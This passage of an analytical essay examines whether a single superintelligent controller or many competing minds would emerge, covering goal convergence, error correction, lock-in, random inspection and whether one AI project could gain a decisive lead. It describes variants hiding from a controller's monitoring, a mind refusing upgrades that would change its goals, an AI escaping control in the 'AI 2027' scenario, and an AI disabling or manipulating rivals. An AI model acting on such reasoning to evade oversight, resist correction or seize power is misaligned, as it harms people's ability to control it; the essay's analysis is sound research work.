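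Sandberg did not claim that layers would work for everything. In Stellar Moments, he distinguished nuclear weapons, which need control from the top, from computer viruses, which antivirus companies and friendly hackers keep in check without anyone in charge. He thought AI might lie somewhere in between. This framing is more useful than the one he and Atkins had argued over, because it allows different answers for different dangers.

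Vita-More asked Yudkowsky what he would do about a country that broke the ban. Yudkowsky imagined that the United States and China had agreed not to build superintelligence, North Korea went ahead anyway, and the two powers bombed its data centres with conventional weapons. This would take a narrow agreement between two great powers, which is much less than the world government More feared. Sandberg agreed that dull treaties can have considerable force, but he pointed out that AI keeps getting smaller and more efficient, while enriching uranium still takes a large plant that is hard to hide. If a dangerous system needs fewer computers every year, inspectors will have to search more and more buildings, and a narrow treaty will come to need the kind of surveillance More objected to.

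## The view that diversity and random exploration would persist anyway

Eugene Leitl, who had asked how large a Sysop would be, doubted that people could choose between one controlling superintelligence and many, though supporters of a single system and most of their opponents agreed that they could. He expected superintelligent beings to multiply, vary and prey on one another as living things always have, whatever their makers intended. He argued the point with Yudkowsky in November 1998, in a discussion that had begun with the question of how many copies of walking ability the world needs.

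### Five billion ways to walk

In *SI: Singleton and programming*, Yudkowsky (1998) doubted that the human race needed "five billion copies of the walking algorithm". He thought ideal efficiency would leave only one mind in all the universes. Sandberg wanted to keep the copies, because otherwise a bad connection to a central server would leave everybody unable to walk. He added that systems with no spare parts and a single central design don't occur in nature and seem too brittle for a changing world.

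Yudkowsky replied that five copies would be enough to deal with a bad connection, but no number of copies would fix a bad design. "Five billion identical systems can fail in perfect synchronization," he wrote. He preferred using several different algorithms for the same job. Sandberg asked whether this wasn't the reason to have individuals, but Yudkowsky didn't think a separate algorithm had to be a person. He had already told the list that he wasn't sure "many" minds and "one" were different, since the modules of a single brain also pass signals to each other.

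Leitl imagined all available matter turned into computers running an ecology of programs, including hosts and parasites. Fetching a skill from a distant library might take too many resources, so each mind would keep its own copy. A mind that stored too many old skills would have less capacity for thinking, and rivals that balanced storage and thinking better would outperform it.

Yudkowsky answered that he didn't believe in a collection of individuals at all, because the goals of very intelligent minds would converge. Leitl asked whether evolution would then stop, and whether Yudkowsky could back that up. Yudkowsky replied by listing what he took to be their assumptions:

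| | Leitl, as Yudkowsky understood him | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | Many entities have conflicting goals, and some try to destroy or consume others | Goals converge on objective values, so nobody competes |
| Evolution | It is nearly always the best way to make something robust and efficient | It is the best method that works without intelligence, and superintelligences can do far better |
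| Design | It is always fragile, because one broken part can bring down the whole | It is fragile when humans do it, because they are slow and attend to one thing at a time |

### Whether goals converge

Yudkowsky compared goals to "pictures of the truth", which grow more alike as people learn more. Astronomers who disagree about a comet can wait and see where it goes, but two minds can agree on every fact about a lake while one wants to fish in it and the other wants to drain it. Their goals would converge only if there were objective values that any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover and obey. Yudkowsky assumed in 1998 that such minds would do both, but Bostrom doubted that they would obey the values they discovered.

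Yudkowsky later changed his mind. On his website, he calls everything he produced in 2002 or earlier completely obsolete, and he argues that a mind able to modify itself precisely will tend to keep the motives it started with. For example, if a mind wants to protect forests and considers an upgrade that would make it stop caring about them, it will predict that the upgrade would lead to fewer forests and refuse it.

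This makes one mind more stable, but it undermines Yudkowsky's old answer to Leitl. If goals converge, it hardly matters how many superintelligences there are. But if each keeps its original goals, a hundred different minds will stay different and have reason to fight. Yudkowsky's case against lasting diversity then depends on one of them winning at the start through a decisive lead.

In 1998 Yudkowsky also gave a version of this argument that didn't involve morality. One way of obtaining computing power, such as expanding at the speed of light or diving into a black hole, might be so much better than the others that every superintelligence would choose it. If they all behaved the same way, selection couldn't favour one over another. Leitl asked how he could predict the details of something nobody had observed, and Yudkowsky cheerfully accused them both of "sheer hubris". But the convergence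 would have to be very exact to prevent selection. Hanson's colonists all use the same method, and small differences in how soon they launch still decide who fills the frontier.

Leitl's position also has a weakness, because evolution can continue without producing variety. In July 1998 Leitl acknowledged that "gray goo", the smallest machine able to copy itself, might be so successful that nothing much more complex could evolve. That world would have hardly any diversity even without a controller.

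### What evolution needs

Evolution by natural selection requires three things:

- Variation: the members of a population differ from one another.
- Inheritance: offspring tend to share their parents' differences.
- Differential survival: because of those differences, some members leave more surviving offspring than others.

The geneticist George Price put these into an equation. Let *z* be the amount of some trait that an individual has, and *w* the number of offspring it leaves. If offspring exactly resemble their parents, the average of *z* changes in one generation by

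Cov(*w*, *z*) / (average *w*),

where the covariance measures how far the trait and the number of offspring rise and fall together. Suppose half the programs on a computer hoard memory, and that hoarders leave 1.1 copies each while the others leave one. The covariance is 0.025 and the average is 1.05, so the hoarders' share goes from 50% to 52.4%. If all the programs are the same, or if hoarding brings no extra copies, the covariance is zero and selection does nothing.

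Perry Metzger had said that getting rid of selection would be like getting rid of gravitation. In January 2004 Yudkowsky answered him with a longer list of conditions for selection, including frequent deaths and many generations. Metzger rejected most of the list. He wrote that many single-celled creatures evolve despite having no fixed lifespan, and that a slight advantage is enough because it grows like compound interest.

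He was right that small advantages compound. If one program in a million has a 1% advantage in each generation, its descendants will equal all the others in number after about 1,400 generations. For programs that copy themselves once a second, that takes 23 minutes. But the advantage accumulates only if nobody interferes, and the controller's job is to interfere.

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich say natural selection requires at least variation, inheritance and differential survival. They were responding to the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who expects natural selection to give AI systems a drive for dominance. Boudry and Friederich argue that the more a process is directed by intelligent agents, the less it resembles Darwinian selection. When a controller decides which programs to copy, the process is more like breeding farm animals than like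 natural selection in the wild. But breeding can also change traits the breeder didn't select for. Farmers who bred chickens to grow fast also got chickens with weak legs, and a controller that bred new minds for speed could change their aims without meaning to.

### Accidental attackers

Leitl thought that a civilisation of identical copies would be wildly unstable, because sooner or later part of some clone would "grow frisky" and spread quickly through the other copies. Yudkowsky accepted that a large enough computer would produce such attackers by accident and would need internal defences. He thought these would be easy to provide, because the complexity of accidental attackers increases only with the logarithm of computing power.

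This is correct for a blind search. A specific pattern of 100 bits, about as much as twelve letters, is one of 2¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10³⁰, possibilities. Trying 10³⁰ patterns at random gives a slightly better than even chance of finding it. Each additional bit doubles the number of trials needed, so even a computer that made 10³⁰ trials every second for a billion years could only be expected to find a pattern of about 155 bits. If many patterns would do equal harm, the search succeeds sooner, but doubling the number of harmful patterns helps only as much as shortening the pattern by one bit.

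Cumulative selection can find a harmful pattern far faster than blind search. A search for a pattern of 1,000 bits might start from a random string, with about half its bits wrong. If it changes one bit at a time, at random, and keeps each change that brings the string closer to the pattern, it needs about 7,000 trials. A blind search would need around 10³⁰¹. The logarithmic limit on blind search therefore no longer offers protection if partly formed attackers do better than their neighbours and survive long enough to improve.

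Yudkowsky mentioned a program where this happens, Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray wrote around 1990. Ray put one short self-copying program into a simulated computer, added random errors and let it run. Parasites appeared that used other programs' copying instructions, then hosts that were immune to them, then parasites that got around the immunity.

Tierra shows that an ecology of this sort can grow from a single ancestor, but Ray designed the system to favour that outcome. He supplied the mutations, did not restore altered programs, and invented a machine language in which they would often still run. Ordinary code is much more likely to break when altered. Leitl himself conceded in October 2000 that most single-bit changes "break it horribly".

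A controller can keep harmful variants from lasting without catching every copy. Suppose a variant multiplies by 1 + *s* in each generation, and the controller finds and removes a fraction *d* of its copies. The variant dies out if (1 + *s*)(1 − *d*) is less than one. Removing 1% of the copies each generation is enough to eliminate a variant that grows by 1%. If the variant doubles, the controller has to remove more than half.

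The controller does have to worry about the variants it misses, because its enforcement can select for attackers that hide well. Suppose the variants double each generation, and it catches 60% of the obvious ones but only 40% of those that look harmless. The obvious ones then shrink by a fifth each generation, while the disguised ones grow by a fifth.

The same problem arises in the body, whose cells reproduce, mutate and pass on their mutations. Cancer develops when some of them escape control. About two people in five get it at some point, so Leitl's brush fire is a real danger in a population descended from one cell. But an elephant has perhaps a hundred times as many cells as a person and seems less likely to die of cancer, probably in part because elephants have about twenty copies of a gene that makes damaged cells destroy themselves, while people have one. Evolution strengthened the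 defences as bodies got larger, and a designer could presumably do the same.

### Outvoting mistakes

A controller can also limit variation directly by preventing copying errors. Freitas and Merkle recommend this for self-copying nanotechnology in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004). They want exact copying and no mixing of designs, so that each generation is the same as the last.

Accurate copying can help evolution as well as prevent it. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Yudkowsky (2007) noted that advanced nanodevices should be able to copy themselves with digital accuracy through thousands of generations. Companies can't do that, which is one reason he thought they hardly evolve. But accurate copying would preserve a useful mutation as well as it preserves the original design, so the safety of the scheme depends on mutations being very rare, or fatal to the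 machine that has them.

The simplest way to make bit errors rare is to store several copies and take a vote. Suppose each copy of a bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping each day, independently of the others. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two flip. There are three ways to choose the two, so the chance is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or three in 10¹². After each vote the system corrects any copy that disagrees, so errors don't build up.

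A mind has a great many bits, so three copies may be too few. For a mind that takes up 10¹⁵ bits, or 125 terabytes, daily votes would give these results:

| Copies | Chance that the vote on one bit is wrong | Wrong bits in the whole mind |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 in 10¹² | 3,000 a day |
| 5 | 1 in 10¹⁷ | One every 100 days |
| 7 | 35 in 10²⁴ | One every 78,000 years |
| 9 | 126 in 10³⁰ | One every 22 billion years |

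Error-correcting codes need much less storage than nine full copies. With either method, random damage is close to a solved problem for anyone who can afford the hardware and keep checking for errors.

The calculation assumes that copies fail independently. If one error in a thousand hits all three copies at once, the vote goes wrong once in 10⁹ times, more than three hundred times as often as before. Adding copies doesn't prevent these shared errors, because every copy gives the same wrong answer. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in June 1996, had two navigation computers running the same software, one as a backup. Both failed on a number too large for the software to handle, the backup a fraction of a second before the main computer. The rocket broke up less than a minute after launch.

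Yudkowsky's separate algorithms would help with this, but less than one might hope. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran each on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance, partly because different programmers found the same cases difficult.

Voting is little use against deliberate attack either. An attacker who finds a way into one copy can use it on all the others, and once he controls most of them, the vote will "correct" the copies he hasn't compromised. Leitl had warned that a shared component would be a very rewarding target. Yudkowsky set this possibility aside in 1998 because he didn't believe that superintelligences would attack each other, a belief that depended on his view that their goals would converge.

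### Aims that last a trillion years

Even perfect storage preserves only the wording of an aim, and the interpretation of that wording can change. The American Constitution has banned "cruel and unusual punishments" since 1791. In 1989 the Supreme Court ruled that states could execute people for murders committed at sixteen or seventeen under this ban, and in 2005 it ruled that they could not, though the text was the same.

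Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do practically any mental work that people can, would make much more durable institutions possible. They think it could preserve detailed descriptions of many different values perfectly, and that institutions run by such AI could competently pursue those values for millions and plausibly trillions of years. Human institutions change because their members die and their successors want something else, but an AI needn't die and can keep backups in many places. They think only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action could then interrupt the institution.

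Whatever aims today's AI systems have are spread through the same billions of numbers that contain everything they know, so learning might change the aims as well. The argument would be simple if an AI kept its goals in a separate file, because one could store the file and let the rest of the mind learn.

Shulman accepts that error correction doesn't cover every change that comes from learning, but he points out that the same program can remain available for eons to judge later changes. A government could store its founding minds, start them up every thousand years and ask whether they approve of what it has become.

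This method is a good answer to slow, unnoticed drift. But the judges of 1791 would have to learn about the modern world before they could rule on it, and what they learned might change their minds. Whoever briefed them would also have a lot of influence over the verdict. The method should keep some aims fixed for a very long time, especially plain ones such as "let nobody else build a superintelligence". It is less convincing for an aim like "prevent coercion", which people already interpret differently.

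*Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'* makes the stronger claim that nobody can work out in advance how a fully autonomous AI's code will end up functioning, because the AI constantly exchanges inputs and outputs with a noisy world. That is probably true, but control doesn't require prediction. A thermostat keeps a room warm by measuring the temperature and responding, without any forecast of when someone will open a window. Controlling an AI this way is hard mainly because nobody yet knows how to measure whether its aims have changed.

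Formation Research, a group that works on lock-in, agrees with Finnveden and colleagues that digital minds could preserve values without error. It proposes ways to break a bad lock-in, such as adding random noise to the AI's internal numbers, limiting its lifespan, or restarting it regularly. It admits that noise would probably make the AI less capable in most cases, and that some of the proposals would fail against a superintelligence, which could remove them. Restarting might even backfire, because it brings back an earlier version of the AI with the earlier aims, which is what a ruler afraid of drift would do.

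### When it pays to be random

A controller needs to explore, because it can't discover anything new by always doing what has worked so far. But it can often explore by a fixed rule rather than at random.

Consider a doctor with two treatments. Treatment A has worked for 60 of 100 patients, and treatment B for two of four. B looks slightly worse, but the doctor knows very little about it. A rule called "upper confidence bound" gives each treatment a score:

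(success rate so far) + √(2 ln *t* / *n*),

where *n* is the number of times the doctor has used that treatment and *t* is the total for all treatments. The second part is a bonus for ignorance. A scores about 0.9 and B about 2.0, so the next patient gets B. If B keeps working only half the time, its bonus shrinks, and after about sixty patients the doctor goes back to A. There are no dice in this. Peter Auer and two colleagues proved in 2002 that the total loss from trying inferior options under such a rule grows only with the logarithm of the number of trials.

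The proof assumes that nobody is choosing the treatments' results to defeat the doctor's rule. Suppose instead that an opponent knows your rule and, in every round, puts a prize behind whichever of two doors you won't open. After a thousand rounds you will have won nothing, although one of the doors must have hidden at least five hundred prizes. If you choose by tossing a coin and the opponent can't predict the result, you will win about five hundred prizes wherever he puts them.

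A controller with disobedient subjects is in this position. If it can inspect one computer in a hundred each day and follows a fixed timetable, anyone who learns the timetable can avoid inspection. If it picks computers at random, a forbidden program has a 1% chance of being found each day, and so about a 3% chance of going undetected for a year.

Searchers who can't communicate also have a reason to randomise. A hundred identically programmed robots sent to explore a hundred caves, with no contact between them, will all enter the same cave if they reason in the same way from the same information. If each picks a cave at random, they will explore about 63 caves in total. But if their maker numbers them beforehand and tells each to take the cave with its own number, they will explore all hundred. Randomness substitutes for a plan made in advance, and a single controller is unusually well placed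 to make such a plan.

### Diversity that a controller allows, uses or cannot stop

Leitl put his view most strongly in May 2002, when he wrote that "singleton scenarios are unphysical." He thought most attempts to build a singleton would fail to start, and nearly all the rest would explode into a "Blight", the monstrous superintelligence in Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*. A tiny number might reach a metastable state, but this would mean long stagnation. He couldn't see why people always imagined one individual when there would be a population.

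A month later Leitl instead called singletons "highly improbable", which is easier to defend. No law of physics prevents a population from living under one authority, and Bostrom's definition allows for this arrangement. Metastable things can also last a long time. Diamond is metastable at the Earth's surface, where graphite is the more stable form of carbon, yet some diamonds are over three billion years old.

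Much of the diversity Leitl had in mind would exist because a controller allowed it. He asked Yudkowsky whether people were in control of bacteria, ants and cockroaches, and observed that humanity hadn't turned into identical Eliezers. But people mostly leave ants alone because they have no reason not to. A singleton could treat poets, religions and odd communities of uploads the same way.

A controller might also want diversity for its own purposes. It could use several algorithms to guard against a shared flaw, and random inspections to catch cheats. In a September 1998 message, Yudkowsky expected an AI to use small evolving processes inside itself without evolving as a whole. Bostrom likewise suggests that a superintelligent singleton might run evolutionary algorithms to increase its internal diversity. It might also maintain a range of societies, so that if one stagnated there would be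 others to learn from. Plenty of evolution could take place in such a world without being an argument against the singleton.

Diversity would count against a controller only if the controller tried to stop it and couldn't. Leitl had a serious reason to expect such diversity. He argued in June 2002 that once every atom belongs to somebody, the only way to multiply is to take what others have. There will then always be something to gain from theft, and the controller can never stop guarding against it.

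People eradicated smallpox, a virus that evolves, by 1980, partly because the vaccine kept working and the virus lived only in humans. They haven't come close to eradicating influenza, which changes its surface from year to year and survives in wild birds. A controller's problem is more like smallpox if it can inspect every computer and restore every altered program, and more like influenza if variants can disguise themselves or live somewhere it can't look.

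Even then, they would have to become dangerous to the controller as well as hard to remove, which is unlikely to happen by chance if the controller keeps correcting errors. A clever citizen who designs an attack is a greater threat. So is a gradual change in how the controller interprets its own aims, since a vote among its copies would not reveal it.

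## Could one project gain a decisive lead?

Yudkowsky's case for a single winner depends on one project getting far enough ahead to stop all the others. This first-mover argument applies I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion to competing projects. Once AI is speeding up the leader's research, rivals a few months behind are still working at the old speed, so the gap widens until the leader can prevent anyone from catching up. If upgrading is the runaway process that Yudkowsky described to den Otter, a gap of weeks could become impossible to close, even if several projects started at about the same time.

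A lead in research would not necessarily give a project the power to stop its rivals, though. A laboratory might have by far the best AI in the world and still have no way to disarm a country with nuclear submarines, or to resist its own government if the police came for its computers.

### UberTool and the mouse

Hanson doubted that any one project could get far ahead of the others in AI research. In the September 1998 debate on the Extropians list, he argued that progress in AI required many little insights, which people need years of reading and experience to accumulate (Hanson 1998, *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*). He contrasted this with Yudkowsky's idea of "a few big wins". John Clark, another member, asked what would happen if the rate of discovery rose astronomically, however many insights were needed. Hanson replied that he would first need to hear a reason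 to expect such a rise.

Vinge thought the most likely outcome was a very hard takeoff spread over fine-grained distributed systems. The others tended not to separate how fast a takeoff would be from who would control it, but a takeoff can be fast without any one party controlling it.

Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the subject in blog posts in late 2008, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). ("Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself very quickly.) Hanson first asked readers to imagine being venture capitalists considering a company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools unusually good at improving one another. It plans to spend millions improving them, keep nearly all the results to itself, and emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this had even a tiny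 chance of working. Hanson thought that tools do sometimes improve one another in bursts, but that the bursts usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three in human history had substantially changed how fast the world economy grows.

The next day Hanson offered the engineer Douglas Engelbart as a real case. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. Six years later he showed a thousand computer professionals working versions of the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson could hardly think of a better candidate for UberTool. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. It had not become radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson doubted that visiting the future to see modern software would have saved the team. Most tools also need thousands of small insights,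 which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. A mouse helps an engineer edit a document but doesn't make the engineer smarter when designing the next mouse, whereas an AI that improves its own ability to design AI becomes a better designer.

His favourite precedent was the human brain. It is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and grows from much the same genes, yet people build spacecraft. He took this to mean that a few changes in a mind's design can have enormous effects. Hanson gave more of the credit to culture, which lets people pass on what they learn. That fits the delay of well over a hundred thousand years between the first people with brains like ours and the first farms.

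Hanson listed factors that decide how far the best competitor will outrun the rest. The gap is larger when quality depends on a few crucial choices and when winning once helps a competitor win again. It is smaller when competitors need one another's products, follow shared standards or can find out what the others are doing. Yudkowsky accepted all these factors and added his own, chiefly the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its input, but the two disagreed about how large each factor would be for AI. Hanson thought information had become much harder to keep from competitors since life began, and that this was why farming and industry spread to many peoples while our form of life seems to have wiped out every other.

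### Big ideas that leak

Today's language models don't fit either man's picture well. Hanson had admired Cyc, a project to type common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Training one general kind of network on an enormous amount of text worked instead, which is much closer to a big win. But it took thousands of engineers and some of the largest data centers ever built, rather than a project in a basement, and rivals copied each advance within months.

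OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, in January 2025. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) suggests that the announcement of o1 greatly helped imitators, because it included a graph showing that the model performed better the longer it thought.

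In the 2008 debate, a few big insights counted as an advantage for the leader, but such insights are also the easiest to steal. A spy can memorize one big insight, whereas ten thousand small ones are scattered among people who may not know which insights matter. Rivals are worst off when a big insight stays secret, and companies now try to keep their insights secret. When the evaluation group METR studied research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic's reason was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers."

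### The length of the takeoff and the length of the lead

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that whether one project gains a decisive lead depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the usual time gap between competitors. He thought a very fast takeoff would favour a single winner, a very slow one would favour several, and one lasting months could lead to either outcome.

Bostrom compared this with earlier races. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, four years and one month after the United States. That lead, very long by the standards of AI companies, did not produce a singleton. The Americans had few bombs at first, and a war to stop the Soviet programme would have been horrific, unpopular and uncertain. He thought a superintelligence might be less hesitant. People usually prefer a comfortable position to a gamble for everything, and leaders have to worry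 that their subordinates won't obey. A machine that valued each additional star as much as the last, and whose parts all shared the same goal, would have neither reason to hold back.

Bostrom also gave a simple equation for the speed of the takeoff. If *I* is the system's intelligence, *O* the effort going into improving it, and *R* the difficulty of improving it further, then

d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*.

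Once the AI does most of the work of improving itself, *O* rises in proportion to *I*. The pace of improvement then depends on the difficulty, *R*. If *R* rises as fast as *I*, the two cancel and the AI improves by the same amount each month. If *R* stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. If *R* falls as *I* rises, each doubling takes less time than the last.

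### What four months are worth

Suppose that a rival follows exactly the same path as the leader, four months later. The ratio of their abilities is then however much the leader has improved in the past four months. With steady exponential growth, this is

2^(lead ÷ doubling time).

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the length of task AI can handle is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a project with a four-month lead has AI that can handle tasks about 2.2 times as long as its rival's AI can (2^(4/3.6)). If neither project changes pace, that ratio will be the same after ten years, even though both will have far more capable AI.

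Faster-than-exponential growth changes this. In the simplest version, ability is proportional to one divided by the time left before some date at which the formula gives infinity. If the leader has *m* months left, a rival four months behind has *m* + 4, so the ratio is 1 + 4/*m*:

| Time left on the leader's curve | Leader's ability compared with the rival's |
|---|---|
| 40 months | 1.1 times |
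| 4 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 5 times |
| 3 days | 41 times |

The rival is no further behind in time, but the gap in capability has become enormous. The leader eventually runs into a limit, such as the supply of chips or the laws of physics, and the rival reaches the same limit four months later. So even explosive growth may give the leader only a brief period of superiority. To make that superiority permanent, the leader has to act against the rival before the period ends.

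Nobody knows which kind of growth to expect. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) note in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that people strongly disagree about how far the trend in task length should bend upwards as models improve, and that this disagreement can lead to vastly different forecasts.

### Why task length is a poor measure of power

A ratio of 2.2 in task length doesn't make one AI 2.2 times as powerful as another. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR estimates the time a human expert needs for each task, gives the tasks to an AI, and fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the human time. The "time horizon" is the human time at which that chance is 50%. The best public models now reach about 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, up from about one hour in March 2025. A rival four months behind would be at about twelve and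 a half hours, so it would fail more often at long tasks but still complete about half of those that take an expert that long.

Equal proportional increases in AI time horizons needn't be equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as those taking thirty. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, about as much as they grow in four months.

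Work inside companies is also messier than a test. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the length of tasks that benchmarks suggest models can complete 80% of the time with the length they complete in practice. The benchmark figure was 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, OpenAI's agents finished without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The newest models had still improved over the year, from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

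Even a perfect test of one model would miss much of what makes its owner powerful. A laboratory with ten times the chips can run ten times as many copies of the model. It may also have more money, better security or a friendlier government. And a small difference in capability can suddenly become a large advantage if the leader's AI can find a flaw in a rival's defences before the rival's AI does.

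### How close the competitors are

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models at the end of 2026. The best downloadable models are Chinese and some months behind. In late 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. These gaps are much shorter than the four years that separated the first two nuclear powers.

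They may understate the leaders' advantage, because companies keep their best models to themselves for a while. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who adds that companies run their models with roughly ten thousand times the computing power available to ordinary users.

Computing power is much harder to copy than an idea. In November 2026 Epoch AI compared Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. It estimated that Horinger had about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its chips use more energy for the same work. Comparing two sites doesn't give the ratio between the two countries, but a gap like this could leave a country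 a few months behind in published models and much further behind in how many copies it could run. If computing power becomes the main constraint on research, China's small delay could grow.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The first-mover argument depends on the leader's AI accelerating the leader's own research, and there is now evidence that this has begun. A team from METR spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Most of the evidence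 comes from tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found signs of acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies have concentrated their training.

A doubling of speed would make a lead more valuable, though perhaps by less than one might expect. Suppose the leader reaches a level of AI that doubles its speed, and the rival reaches the same level four months later. In those four months the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in eight at the old speed. Afterwards both move at the new speed, and the leader stays four months ahead. If ability used to double every 3.6 months, the ratio of the leader's ability to the rival's has risen from 2.2 to 4.7. The ratio will keep growing only if the leader keeps finding speed-ups before the rival does.

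Competitors are getting faster too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and was aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028. A decisive lead depends on the difference between one company's speed-up and everyone else's, which METR's study of a single company can't measure.

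The speed-up may also stop. If experiments take up 30% of a research project's time and can't go any faster without more chips, infinitely fast researchers would make the project only 3.3 times as fast. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson of Forethought takes METR's report as strong evidence that AI will soon do all of AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. The doubling so far rules out the view that a shortage of computing power makes extra researchers nearly useless, but such a shortage could still limit progress later, which he had always found more plausible.

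"AI 2027", a scenario published in April 2025, forecasts the faster outcome. In it, the AI of an invented American company, OpenBrain, takes over the company's research during 2027. China steals one of OpenBrain's models, and by October the best Chinese project is only two months behind. OpenBrain has a large advantage in computing power, but the Americans don't feel safe slowing down with such a small lead. In one ending, OpenBrain carries on and its AI escapes control.

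In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. They changed their minds after METR's report. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that progress was 1.7 times as fast with AI's help as it would be without it, which put that part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. All of them now think that an AI better than the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They also think China will probably be able to steal the recipe for training it, and perhaps the model itself. So they expect a very fast takeoff, but they don't think the leader could easily keep the technology to itself.

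### Outgrowing everyone else

A leader might not have to attack anyone if its economy could grow much larger than all the others combined. In another essay, published by Forethought in 2025, Davidson examines whether a country could do this. Under ordinary exponential growth it couldn't, since two economies growing at the same rate keep the same relative size. But if advanced AI lets countries use their output to create more workers, who then produce more output, growth may become faster than exponential. A larger economy would then grow faster than a smaller one and eventually produce nearly everything.

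Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and the countries that produce the rest could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to gain a decisive lead this way. Davidson thinks AI might raise the American share above half. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a comparable rise would bring the American share to about 70%. A group of allied countries could also start with more than half.

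Davidson finds copying a more serious obstacle. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, because most factories and workers are there. A superintelligent system in California would soon be teaching German engineers to build better robots in Germany, and the robots would stay there. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid some of its companies' most profitable sales. He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only through a large and disciplined effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks an alliance trying to exclude authoritarian countries is most likely to make that effort, and a small group that had seized power at home might too.

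A comment on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks will become rarer once AI does the research, since no human employee will know anything worth stealing. On this view, even a small nation could outgrow the world if it had a head start of years, or maybe months, and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. This is a fair objection to relying on spies, but it is weaker against Davidson's German factory, where the customers learn by using what they bought.

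A single company would find it harder to gain a decisive lead. The world has about $400 trillion of machines, buildings and other physical capital. Suppose a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI acquired $1 trillion of it and had nine months before rivals caught up. To exceed the world's current total in that time, its capital would have to double about every month, which would bring it to $512 trillion. At Davidson's original estimate of one doubling a year, it would have $1.7 trillion. He later decided that faster doubling was more plausible than he had thought, because the company would by then have AI well beyond human level. But its government would also have those nine months to notice what the company was doing.

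### The power to disarm

A leader in a hurry would need to disable its rivals directly, and disabling nuclear weapons would require very high reliability. Suppose a rival has 200 warheads ready to launch, and the leader's AI can find and disable each one with 99% reliability. If the failures are independent, the chance that none survives is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. On average, two would survive. To have a 90% chance of stopping them all, the leader would need a reliability of about 99.95%, and it could never test the plan on the rival's weapons.

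A superintelligence might find a single weakness that let it disable all 200 at once, such as a flaw in the system that passes on launch orders. An attack through that weakness would disable all of them or none, so the calculation wouldn't apply. It might also persuade or bribe people instead of fighting. Nobody can rule out these possibilities for a mind much cleverer than ours, but a few months' lead in research doesn't establish any of them.

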